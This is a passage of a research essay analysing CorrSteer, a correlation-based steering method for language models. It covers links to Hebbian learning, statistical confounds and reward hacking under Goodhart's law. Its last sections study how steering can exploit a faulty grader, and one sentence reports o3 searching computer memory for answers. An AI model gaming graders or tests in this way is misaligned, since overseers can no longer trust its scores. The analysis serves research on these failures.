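In this formula, *p* and *q* are the layer's input and output, and *p* *q*ᵀ is a table of every input number multiplied by every output number. The symbol ∘ means that each entry is multiplied by its own learning rate from *α*. The network computes *η*, which controls how much the connections change at each moment. It plays the role of the broadcast signal, but it is not a reward. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs gets a million separate changes, while a steering vector for the same output has 1,000 numbers.

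A stronger connection has an effect only when its input is active, so its effect depends on the situation. In the T-shaped maze, the animal learns to turn left at this particular junction. The equivalent of steering would be to make the "turn left" cells more excitable, which would bias the animal to the left at every junction, including those with food on the right. Steering a language model is less crude because, although it adds the same vector in every context, later layers can respond to that vector differently.

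CorrSteer still resembles a three-factor rule for biases alone if a bias is treated as a connection from an imaginary cell that is always active, as engineers often do. The presynaptic factor is then always 1, and the product of the three factors reduces to the receiving unit's activity times the reward. A rule can omit the activity of one of the two cells and still belong to the covariance family, as Loewenstein's does. But CorrSteer does not change a connection between two actual units, which is the part of Hebb's proposal that the slogan "cells that fire together wire together" describes.

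Learning rules also run in a loop, in which each change alters the animal's behavior and the resulting rewards shape the next change. If a connection becomes too strong and the reward drops, a covariance rule can weaken it again. Frémaux and Gerstner say that such rules typically need thousands of trials. CorrSteer uses a similar number of answers, but it collects them all from the unsteered model and then takes one large step. Even where the covariance points in the right direction, improvement is guaranteed only if the step is small enough. An operator could repeatedly remeasure the features with steering on and adjust the vector. That would be closer to learning, but it would also give the procedure more chances to exploit a faulty grader.

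### When activity times reward follows the gradient

Suppose that a unit's activity is its usual value plus random noise *ξ*, with an average of zero and a variance of *σ*², and that the noise is independent of everything else. If the noise is small, the reward is roughly

*R* ≈ *R*₀ + *g* *ξ*

where *R*₀ is the reward without the noise and *g* is the slope, or how much the reward rises per unit of extra activity. Multiplying by *ξ* and averaging removes *R*₀, because it is unrelated to the noise:

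Cov(*R*, *ξ*) = *g* *σ*², so *g* = Cov(*R*, *ξ*)/*σ*²

For example, let the noise be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose that the model succeeds 56% of the time when the noise is +1 and 50% when it is −1. The average of noise times score is (0.56 − 0.50)/2 = 0.03. The variance is 1, so the estimated slope is three percentage points per unit of noise. This is correct because success rises by six points over two units. We can calculate the slope without knowing how the perturbed unit affects the output. *Gradient learning in spiking neural networks by dynamic perturbation of conductances* uses the same argument for noise in the inputs to simulated nerve cells.

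Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result. The paper introduced a family of rules called REINFORCE, in which each adjustable number in a network changes by

Δ*w* = *α* (*R* − *b*) × ∂ ln *P*/∂*w*

Here *P* is the probability of the output that the unit produced, and *α* is the learning rate. The last term shows how to change *w* to make that output more likely. For a unit with normally distributed noise and an adjustable mean, this term is *ξ*/*σ*², the noise divided by its variance. Williams showed that if every learning rate is the same, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward. The noise doesn't have to be small for this, and the reward doesn't have to be smooth, so it can be a score of 0 or 1.

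The proof holds for any baseline *b*, including zero, that does not depend on the output the unit has just produced. Because the noise averages zero, its product with a constant baseline also averages zero, so the baseline affects only how erratic the updates are. Williams concluded from experiments that a baseline tracking recent rewards can greatly speed up learning. Feature strengths, by contrast, are never negative and rarely average zero. If the program does not subtract the averages, as is the case for the coefficient, they change the result itself.

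Applied to connections, the same idea is called node perturbation. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024), the rule is

Δ*w* = −(*η*/*σ*²) (*L*′ − *L*) *ξ* *x*ᵀ

where *L* is the network's error without noise, *L*′ is the error with it and *x* is the input. All three factors are present: the change in performance, the noise in the receiving unit and the activity of the sending units. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) notes that REINFORCE and node perturbation coincide when the noise is Gaussian and uncorrelated.

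So a rule can resemble Hebb's and still follow the reward gradient. *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019) derives such a rule by treating each simulated nerve cell as an agent that tries to maximise the long-term average reward. The resulting update is qualitatively similar to Hebb's postulate. The derivation is possible because the cells fire randomly.

The features inside a language model do not have that randomness, because the prompt and the tokens so far determine each feature's strength, apart from tiny rounding differences. Williams considered networks like this, with deterministic hidden units and random outputs. In such networks, the correlation rule applies to the outputs, and computing the gradient for the hidden units requires a backward pass.

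R-max shows the difference clearly. It subtracts the expected activity, given the input, from the actual activity. For a hidden feature the two are the same, so applying R-max token by token to a language model's features would change nothing.

Someone could deliberately add noise to the features and correlate that noise with the score. But noise also makes answers worse, and with hundreds of thousands of features it would have to be very small. With 4,000 answers, a success rate near one half and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of one feature's slope would be about 0.8 percentage points per unit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be about 8 points, too imprecise to detect most useful features. The natural variation in feature strength from prompt to prompt is a tempting alternative because it is often much larger and using it doesn't make answers worse.

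### When the activity arises by itself

Let the score depend on a feature and on everything else, which we can call *u*:

*y* = *β* *z* + *u*

The number *β* is the feature's causal effect, the change in the score if someone raises the feature by one unit and leaves the rest alone. The covariance is then

Cov(*z*, *y*) = *β* Var(*z*) + Cov(*z*, *u*)

Independent noise makes the last term zero, so dividing by the variance gives the causal effect. If the activity arises by itself, the last term remains, and this confounding term can be larger than the causal term and have the opposite sign.

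Suppose the model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a feature is either on or off during each answer. The feature lowers the chance of success by five percentage points on both kinds of question, but it is on mostly during easy ones.

| | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard questions | 9 of 20 right (45%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
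| All questions | 81 of 100 right (81%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

Overall, the model's accuracy is 22 points higher when this harmful feature is on. In the formula, *β* is −0.05 and the variance of *z* is 0.25, so the causal term is −0.0125. Easy questions add 0.45 to the chance of success and have a covariance of 0.15 with the feature, so the confounding term is 0.0675. The total is 0.055, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, not far below the 0.294 that Cho and colleagues list for the layer 17 feature on MMLU. Yet switching the feature on for every question would lower accuracy from 70% to 67.5%.

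If a coin toss decided whether the feature was on, the feature would be on for half of the easy questions and half of the hard ones, on average. The expected success rates would then be 67.5% with it on and 72.5% with it off, so the comparison would give the correct answer of −5 percentage points.

The same problem arises with nerve cells. Lansdell and Kording (2023), in *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, define a cell's causal effect as the difference in reward between forcing it to fire and forcing it to stay silent. Simply comparing the reward when the cell did and didn't fire gives a biased estimate if its activity is correlated with that of other cells. In their simulation of two cells with shared input, learning from this simple comparison worked when the cells' noise was nearly independent, and took a more direct path than their own method. When the noise correlation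 was 0.5, it converged slowly or not at all. In larger simulated networks, the error of the simple comparison varied by three orders of magnitude with the strength of the correlation.

Their remedy uses the fact that a nerve cell fires only if its input crosses a threshold. They compare occasions when the input just reached the threshold with occasions when it just fell short. The rest of the network is in nearly the same state in both cases, so a difference in reward must come from the firing. This method does not carry over to the autoencoders that Cho and colleagues use, although these also have thresholds, below which a feature counts as inactive. The autoencoder only reads the model's activations while the program collects its statistics, so a feature crossing its threshold has no sudden effect on the model to measure.

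Correlation between units is less harmful when a rule changes all of them together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and that they alone determine a score. Raising the first by one unit lowers the score by 1, and raising the second by one unit increases it by 3. The measured covariances with the score are

−1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4 for the first feature

3 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2 for the second

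The sign for the first feature is wrong, but a rule that raises both features in proportion to their covariances still improves the score, by −1.4 + 6.6 = 5.2. This change cannot be negative because it equals the variance of the two features' combined contribution to the score.

Scott and Frank (2021) argue in *Beyond gradients* that correlated noise can be useful. With a three-factor rule, it makes cells learn the slope of the reward along particular combinations of activity instead of the full gradient. This can help a network generalise and keep tasks from interfering with each other.

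CorrSteer doesn't have this protection, because it selects only a few of the correlated features and sets their strengths with a formula that includes their averages. If the two features above were in different layers and had coefficients of 20 and 2, adding both would change the score by −20 + 6 = −14. If question difficulty also affects the score, even raising every feature in proportion to its covariance may lower the score.

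Cho and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that correlation is used only to select candidate features, and that intervention then tests whether amplifying them helps. Only CorrSteer-P runs that test, which makes the kind of forced change that Lansdell and Kording use to define a causal effect. The test would reject the harmful feature in the table if there were enough validation questions to detect a small loss. It has an advantage over a gradient because it applies a change of the size that the program will use, although only to one feature at a time. But it cannot recover a helpful feature that is active mainly on hard questions, because that feature's correlation with reward would be negative and it would never become a candidate.

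### How much of the comparison holds

CorrSteer resembles Hebbian learning in its statistics. It chooses features by a rescaled version of the quantity that drives covariance rules, and its coefficient, multiplied by the success rate, is the average of a gated Hebbian rule. Theoretical results about unsubtracted averages therefore apply to the coefficient, except for the sign of the leftover term. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a model in which the average of *H* is slightly negative, so the leftover term weakens every connection that reward does not specifically support. In CorrSteer, feature strengths cannot be negative, so the leftover term can only increase the coefficient.

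The comparison with Hebbian rules fails as an account of learning. CorrSteer changes no connections and does not adjust to the results of its steering. It also lacks the independent noise that lets REINFORCE and R-max follow the reward gradient. Adding that noise would not protect a model from a bad grader, because any errors in the reward would also be in the gradient.

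## Statistical analysis: assigning one score to many prompts, tokens and features

Even with a perfect grader, outcome-correlated steering assigns only one score to each answer, though the answer depends on the question, hundreds of tokens and thousands of features. Success can be misattributed at each of these levels. A feature can correlate with success because it is active on easy questions. Pooling activations across tokens can hide the moment when a feature mattered, or give a feature credit for appearing in long answers. Some of the thousands of features will also correlate with success by chance, which is the only one of these problems that collecting more answers fixes.

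### Easy and hard questions

The harmful feature in the earlier example gained credit from easy questions while lowering accuracy. A feature with no effect on accuracy shows how strongly question difficulty alone can correlate a feature with reward. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions, getting 80% right, and 50 hard ones, getting 20% right. The feature is on for 40 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones.

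| | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 32 of 40 right (80%) | 8 of 10 right (80%) |
| Hard questions | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 8 of 40 right (20%) |
| All questions | 34 of 50 right (68%) | 16 of 50 right (32%) |

The feature does not affect the score on either kind of question. Across all 100 questions, its covariance with the score is 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, and both variances are 0.25, so the correlation is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Only six of the 25 features that Cho and colleagues list for MMLU on Gemma-2 2B have a higher correlation.

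Real models represent difficulty in a form that features could pick up. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the model had written anything. The probes' estimates had a rank correlation with the true values of 0.83 to 0.87 for how hard humans find a question, and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how misleading this can be for probes that predict success from the start of an answer. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. If a fraction *λ* of these right–wrong pairs comes from the same question, then

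AUROC = *λ* × AUROC(same question) + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC(different questions)

With one answer per question, *λ* is zero and the result depends entirely on comparisons between questions. The useless feature in the table has an AUROC of 0.68 overall and 0.5 within each group. Bulut's reconstruction of a published probe showed a similar gap. Four tokens into the answer, its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. An estimate of difficulty that ignored the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. CorrSteer also normally has one answer per question, so its correlations have the same weakness.

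Question difficulty may not explain all of a probe's signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that not controlling for difficulty made the apparent signal about three times as large, but on a logic task some signal remained when the question was held fixed. A repeat on another version of the model was inconclusive. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval from 46% to 67%.

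### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to remove difficulty. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes *G* answers to the same prompt, and each answer's credit is its score minus the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G)/*G*

An easy question raises every score in its group, so the subtraction cancels the increase. In the table, this amounts to subtracting 0.8 from every easy score and 0.2 from every hard one. With the feature on, the easy questions then contribute 32 × 0.2 − 8 × 0.8 = 0 and the hard ones contribute 2 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 0, so the feature no longer gets false credit. The animal with two tasks likewise needed a separate average for each task.

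The subtraction doesn't require gradients. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) centres activations within each problem, then subtracts the average activation of failed attempts from that of successful ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) samples eight answers per question and keeps the questions that have at least one right and one wrong answer. CorrSteer could do the same by keeping temporary sums for each prompt, but it would need eight times as many answers, and many would be useless because all eight in a group would be right or all eight wrong. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time produces a mixed group in 83% of cases, but at a success rate of 95% this falls to 34%.

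Answers to the same prompt have identical activations until they diverge, so single-token answers to a multiple-choice question have no differences in activation to compare. Every correlation that CorrSteer finds on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBQ therefore comes from comparing different questions. An operator could compare only questions on which the model has similar success rates, which would remove differences in difficulty but not others, such as subject.

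### What pooling does to a long answer

GRPO corrects for the prompt but gives every token in an answer the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical answer lengths of about 500 tokens for school mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

CorrSteer handles long answers by pooling each feature's activations across tokens. Suppose a 300-token solution succeeds exactly when a feature fires with strength 9 at one decisive token, which happens in half of the answers. The feature also fires with strength 3 at a random 5% of tokens, where it has no effect. Under mean pooling, the decisive token adds 9/300 = 0.03 to the feature's average, while background firing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.038 across answers. The correlation between this average and success is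 only 0.37, even though the feature's firing at the decisive token determines the outcome. For a 3,000-token solution, the correlation would be 0.12.

Max pooling gives 9 for every success and 3 for nearly every failure, so the correlation is almost 1. But pooling discards the position, so the result doesn't show where the feature was useful.

A feature's maximum activation also tends to rise with answer length, because a longer answer gives the feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on one token in 500 and has no effect on the answer will fire at least once in 18% of 100-token answers and 63% of 500-token answers. If half the answers are long, and long answers succeed 70% of the time and short ones 40%, the feature's correlation with success is 0.14. If long answers fail more often instead, the correlation is negative and CorrSteer discards the feature, along with useful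 features that the same bias pushes below zero. Mean pooling avoids this bias, because the expected average doesn't depend on length.

Whichever pooling method selects the feature, a constant push cannot be limited to the token where it helps. In the 300-token example, the mean-pooled coefficient is 0.18, a fiftieth of the strength required at the decisive token, and 0.15 of that is background. A max-pooled coefficient is large enough, but it applies to the other 299 tokens too. Suppose this stronger push raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points at the decisive token but lowers it by 0.05 points at every other token. The losses total about 15 points, so steering makes the model worse even with the right feature. Cho and colleagues similarly attribute the method's poor results on GSM8K to different steps requiring different steering.

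### Eligibility traces and running predictions

Replacing pooling with a fading eligibility trace would not solve this. An event 299 tokens before the end keeps 5% of its strength if the trace loses 1% per token, but less than a millionth if it loses 5% per token. The decay rate therefore determines whether credit reaches much of the answer or only the last few dozen tokens.

Animals have an advantage here. Because dopamine cells also respond to cues that predict a reward, a trace has to last only until the next informative cue. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a value function *V*, which predicts the final score from the text so far. Let *δ*ₜ be the change in this prediction when the model writes token *t*, with the actual score replacing the prediction at the end. A common formula, generalised advantage estimation, gives the token a credit of

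*A*ₜ = *δ*ₜ + *λ* *δ*ₜ₊₁ + *λ*² *δ*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *λ* acts like the decay rate of a trace and is unrelated to the fraction in Bulut's formula. This version leaves out discounting of later rewards. At *λ* = 1, the sum reduces to the final score minus the prediction made before the token, so the outcome of the whole answer affects every token's credit. At *λ* = 0, a token gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction.

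A short trace is therefore only as good as the predictions. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, improved them by showing the value function other answers to the same prompt, with their scores. In the middle third of an answer, this cut the average prediction error from 0.29 to 0.12. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 1,024 answers and tested it on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems:

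| Value function | Accuracy at *λ* = 0.99 | Accuracy at *λ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| With other scored answers | 16.56% | 29.27% |

GRPO reached 18.96%, compared with 9.48% for the untrained model. Precise credit helped a great deal when the predictions were good and hurt when they were poor. The experiment tested only one small model on mathematics problems marked right or wrong.

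Manvi and colleagues do not give the value function the final score of the answer it is evaluating, and this restriction matters for anyone adapting the idea. When they included the score as a test, training error fell to zero, but the token-by-token values had no correlation with those of the working version. The function could repeat the final score at every token, leaving no changes in value to give credit for. CorrSteer's pooled statistics have a similar limitation, because each answer's score applies equally to all of its tokens.

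### Token credit without gradients

Training a value function requires gradients, but values can also be estimated without them, by sampling. *VinePPO* (2024) stops at an intermediate point in an answer, samples several continuations and averages their scores. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed from just before a step and 6 of 8 succeed from just after it, the step is credited with 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. VinePPO uses these estimates to train a model with gradients, but a steering program could correlate each feature's strength at a token with the change in estimated value at that token, instead of correlating a pooled strength with the final score.

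Another approach is to replace one token and compare the results. The token's credit is the average score of continuations after the original token minus the average after an alternative. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested the reliability of such estimates on GSM8K at tokens where the model had been nearly undecided. In 9% to 23% of cases, two identical runs disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the software groups its calculations, were enough to change the continuations. Using software that removes these differences eliminated the disagreement.

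With four continuations on each side and a success rate near one half, a token's credit still has a standard error of about 35 percentage points. Sampling four continuations at each of 300 tokens in 4,000 answers would require 4.8 million continuations, so a program would have to sample only some of the tokens. Matteson found that restarting a model from text adds errors whose average is consistent with zero, so they largely cancel in averages over many tokens. These errors matter more when a program uses token credits to select a few "critical" tokens, which is a reason to use the credits in an average instead, as a correlation does.

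Zhang describes several other methods whose credit scores a program could compute without a backward pass through the language model:

| Method | How it assigns credit |
|---|---|
| RED (2024) | Fits a linear regression to a reward model's activations to estimate each token's share of the score |
| SPO (2025) | Splits an answer into segments and compares the outcomes of answers that share the text up to that segment |
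| SPRO (2025) | Removes one step and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls |
| InT (2026) | Has the model propose a change to one step and checks whether the outcome changes |

RED needs a reward model, and any errors in that model would carry over to the token credits. Finer credit can also create new ways to hack the reward. For example, if a step's value is the sum of the expected scores of later steps, a model can gain credit by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. PURE, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, uses the lowest later score instead, so that good steps cannot make up for a bad one.

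Better credit assignment would improve the choice of features, but a constant vector would still push at every token. The token-by-token policy in *Control Reinforcement Learning* can limit steering to particular tokens, but training it requires gradients. Cho and colleagues used it to raise Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 54.6% to 55.7%. MISVO learns a separate vector for each position and, like GRPO, compares each score with those of other answers to the same prompt. However, Entesari and colleagues credit every position with the whole answer's reward, even though position 137 may be the decisive step in one answer and a comma in the next. A gradient-free alternative would be to add the vector only when a measured condition is met, such as the feature already being active. Cho and colleagues suggest varying the coefficient by position as an extension of CorrSteer.

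### The luckiest of 16,384 features

Even with the right tokens, the program must choose among thousands of features, and some will match the scores by accident. If a feature has nothing to do with the score, its correlation over *n* answers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The largest of *D* independent draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln *D*) standard deviations above the average. The largest correlation to expect from chance is therefore about

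*r*_max ≈ √(2 ln *D* / *n*)

An autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B has *D* = 16,384 features per layer, so 2 ln *D* is 19.4. The table compares the result with the correlations Cho and colleagues report for the best feature in each layer.

| Benchmark | Answers used | Largest chance correlation | Reported correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 108 | 0.42 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
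| MMLU | 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.12 to 0.40 |

All the reported values are above the chance level, though on GSM8K seven of the 25 are below 0.2. CorrSteer-S searches all 25 layers at once, which raises the chance levels to 0.49, 0.16 and 0.08. On HarmBench, a correlation of 0.74 from 108 answers has a standard error of about 0.04, so the top feature in a layer may not be better than the runners-up. Its correlation is also likely to be an overestimate, because the program chose the feature for its high correlation. Measuring the correlation again on new answers would correct for that.

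The formula assumes that the features are independent of the score and of one another, and that their strengths are roughly normally distributed. For one pair of independent normal variables, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of the squared correlation, a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (*n* − 2)/2. With that distribution, the expected maximum for 108 answers is closer to 0.37 than to 0.42. Correlated features also lower the expected maximum, because they act like a smaller number of independent ones.

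Rarely active features can break the formula in the other direction. Suppose a feature is active in only one answer, and that answer happens to be one of *m* right ones. However strong the activation was, the correlation is then about

*r* = √((1 − *p*)/*m*)

where *p* is the success rate. If very few answers are right, this is large. For seven right answers and a success rate below 1%, it is about 0.377. The features that Cho and colleagues list for LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA have a correlation of exactly 0.377 in nine of the 31 layers. The likeliest explanation is that each of these features was active in a single right answer. The unsteered model's success rate on SimpleQA is 0.43%, so about four in every thousand features that are active in only one answer would land on a right one by luck, and each layer has about 32,000 features. A minimum number of active answers per feature would exclude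 such cases.

### What shuffling the scores can test

A program can also estimate the chance level without assuming normal distributions. It shuffles the scores among the answers, recomputes every correlation and records the largest, then repeats these steps many times. With running sums, each shuffle needs only one additional Σ*zy* per feature. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) recommends comparing an observed correlation with the 90th or 95th percentile of the largest spurious ones.

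Cho and colleagues ran a version of this control on MMLU. With shuffled scores, they report a correlation of 0.038 in layer 1 and 0.0 in every other layer, with "no features above threshold". These values are surprisingly low, because with 4,000 answers and 16,384 independent features, the largest chance correlation should be about 0.06 in every layer. A maximum of 0.038 would be expected from fewer than a hundred features. Many features may have been inactive, but the zeros probably reflect the threshold, which Cho and colleagues do not define. The control therefore doesn't show how large a correlation can arise by chance.

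Cho and colleagues also steered the model with features selected from shuffled scores. Accuracy fell to 6.24%, from 52% without steering, and randomly chosen features did about as badly. When the model could answer only with one of the four letters, it got 28.6% right with either set of features, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The real scores clearly contain information that improves the selection. But avoiding features that wreck the model's answers is a weak test of a selection method, and shuffling cannot show what kind of information the scores provide.

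Shuffling the scores cannot detect confounding because it also breaks the link between the score and difficulty. In the easy-and-hard example, shuffling all 100 scores would reduce the useless feature's correlation from 0.36 to around zero, just as it would for a useful feature. More data would not expose the confounding either. With 4,000 answers, 0.36 is five times the chance level, so the useless feature would pass the test easily.

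Shuffling the scores separately within the easy questions and within the hard ones is more informative. The correlation then stays at about 0.36 on average, which means that difficulty accounts for all of it. For a feature that also helped within each group, the correlation would drop. This test requires an estimate of how hard each question is for the model, but no gradients or additional answers.

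## Conceptual analysis: how errors in the reward carry over

Sampling more answers and assigning credit more finely make the correlations a more accurate guide to what the grader rewards, but cannot correct the grader's errors. If the grader is biased toward long answers or a confident tone, accurate correlations will reflect that bias too.

### When a score is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The definition concerns policies, which are rules that give the probability of each possible action. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible answer to each prompt. Steering changes those probabilities, so each choice of feature and coefficient can produce a different policy.

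Let *J*₁ be the average score that a policy gets from the grader, and *J*₂ the average of what the designers want. The two measures are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies *π* and *π*′ such that

*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′)

Switching from *π* to *π*′ then raises the score and makes the results worse.

An imperfect reward isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a higher reward never means a less clean house. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot gets more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

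Safe cases like the two-room reward depend on limiting what the robot can do. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction, any two measures are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. Steering has far fewer options. CorrSteer-S picks one of 409,600 features in Gemma-2 2B and computes the coefficient by formula, so a given batch of scored answers can produce at most 409,600 steered models. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some imperfect but informative score is safe to optimise.

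This is a real difference from unrestricted reinforcement learning, but the guarantee is weak because it shows only that a safe grader exists, not that the grader in use is safe. However, Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a hackable score may never lead to hacking if the learner never finds the bad policy.

### A grader that likes a confident tone

Suppose a model writes 100 answers. Half are correct, half are confident in tone, and the two properties are unrelated. The grader passes 60 of them:

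| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 25 of 25 pass | 15 of 25 pass |
| Hedged | 15 of 25 pass | 5 of 25 pass |

The grader passes 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. It also passes 80% of confident answers and 40% of hedged ones, so confidence raises the pass rate as much as correctness does. Each property has a covariance with passing of 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. The variances are 0.25 for the property and 0.24 for the score, so both correlations are 0.1/√(0.25 × 0.24) ≈ 0.41.

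CorrSteer measures correctness and tone only through the model's features, and some features track a property better than others. Suppose one feature is on in 95% of confident answers and 5% of hedged ones, while another is on in 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The first feature's correlation with confident tone is then 0.9, and the second's correlation with correctness is 0.6. If the features' errors are unrelated to the grading, the correlation with passing is 0.9 × 0.41 ≈ 0.37 for the tone feature and 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.24 for the correctness feature, so CorrSteer-S selects the tone feature.

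These percentages are invented, but a gap in this direction is plausible because tone is visible in the words the model writes, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not know. If CORAL's premise is right, information about correctness is also spread over many neurons.

Now suppose that steering makes every answer confident and changes nothing else. The pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, while correctness stays at 50%. Making every answer correct without changing the tone would also have raised the pass rate to 80%, so the pass rate alone cannot distinguish the two changes.

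CorrSteer-P's validation test does not catch this error, because it uses the same faulty score. Steering with the tone feature on new questions raises that score by 20 percentage points, which correctly shows that the feature causes higher scores, so the method keeps it. Cho and colleagues also measure unintended damage with the side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that go from right to wrong. This ratio is zero if the same grader decides what counts as right and every answer that passed before still passes.

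Steering could even make the answers much worse without the grader registering a loss. The pass rates in the table follow a simple formula:

P(pass) = 0.2 + 0.4 × correct + 0.4 × confident

where each property is 1 if present and 0 if not. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes misspecified rewards in a similar way, as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Here the two weights are equal. When every answer is confident, the pass rate is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the accuracy. If confident phrasing made the model careless and accuracy fell from 50% to 10%, the pass rate would still rise, from 60% to 64%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* also gives an example in which optimising a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive in training.

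If accuracy stays at 50%, the unsteered and confident models don't form a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because they are equally accurate. But suppose steering with the correctness feature would raise accuracy to 70%, giving a pass rate of 68%. The confident model would still have the higher pass rate, at 80%, but the designers would prefer the more accurate model. The score is therefore hackable if both models are available.

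A small independent check would expose the problem. If the rise to 80% came entirely from correctness, every answer would be correct. An expert who marked ten of the confident model's answers would find about five mistakes on average, and the chance of finding none is one in 1,024.

### Where the errors enter

Economists and AI researchers call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

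Regressional Goodhart affects the choice of features. In its simplest form the measure is the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for high noise. For a feature, let *t* be what the score should have been and *e* the grader's error, so that *y* = *t* + *e*. Then

Cov(*z*, *y*) = Cov(*z*, *t*) + Cov(*z*, *e*)

Choosing the largest total favours features whose last term is large. If the grader's mistakes are random, that term is only sampling error and shrinks as answers accumulate, but it does not shrink if the mistakes follow a pattern. For a feature that tracked tone perfectly, Cov(*z*, *t*) would be zero and the whole covariance of 0.1 would come from the grader's errors.

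The coefficient can cause extremal Goodhart by pushing a feature beyond its observed range. A relationship that holds over the usual range can fail outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the earlier six-answer example, steering would raise feature B to about 41, though the highest observed strength was 22. The six scores contain no information about what happens at that strength. The model may write badly, or it may write text so unlike ordinary answers that the grader misjudges it.

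*Breaking Bad* (2026) found such a limit by adding a vector, associated with a task going badly, to a model's activations. The vector changed behaviour without impairing the model when its length was at most a quarter of the activation's normal length. Larger vectors began to impair the model, and a vector of half the normal length in the negative direction left it largely unable to interpret failure.

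Adding the vector can also lead to causal Goodhart, even at moderate strength. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' marks, which raises the measure without improving what the students know. Making answers sound confident similarly raises the reward without improving the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which length and quality share a cause. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length. Selecting for that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

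Adversarial Goodhart needs an agent with goals of its own that works against the measure. CorrSteer's program has no such goals, but the model it steers might. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate their graders. That assumption is no longer safe, since o3 has searched the computer's memory for the answer. If a model already cheats in some of the scored answers, steering can strengthen the activations that accompany the cheating. Repeating the procedure gives this more chances to happen.

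El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the Goodhart effect weak if over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. A pass-or-fail score helps by limiting how wrong the grader can be about any single answer, but it doesn't rule out harm, because the grader can still make the same moderate mistake thousands of times.

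### Selecting the best of many answers

Researchers have measured reward hacking in another method that does not change the model's weights. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a network called the reward model predicts how good each one is, and a program returns the answer with the highest score. The program relies more heavily on the reward model as *n* grows.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define hacking for inference-time methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. As a setting such as *n*, the number of answers sampled, increases, the measured reward rises and the answers move further from what the model would normally write. Hacking occurs when the true reward starts to fall while the measured reward keeps rising, and the value of the setting where this begins is the hacking threshold. They compare this to the winner's curse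 in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates.

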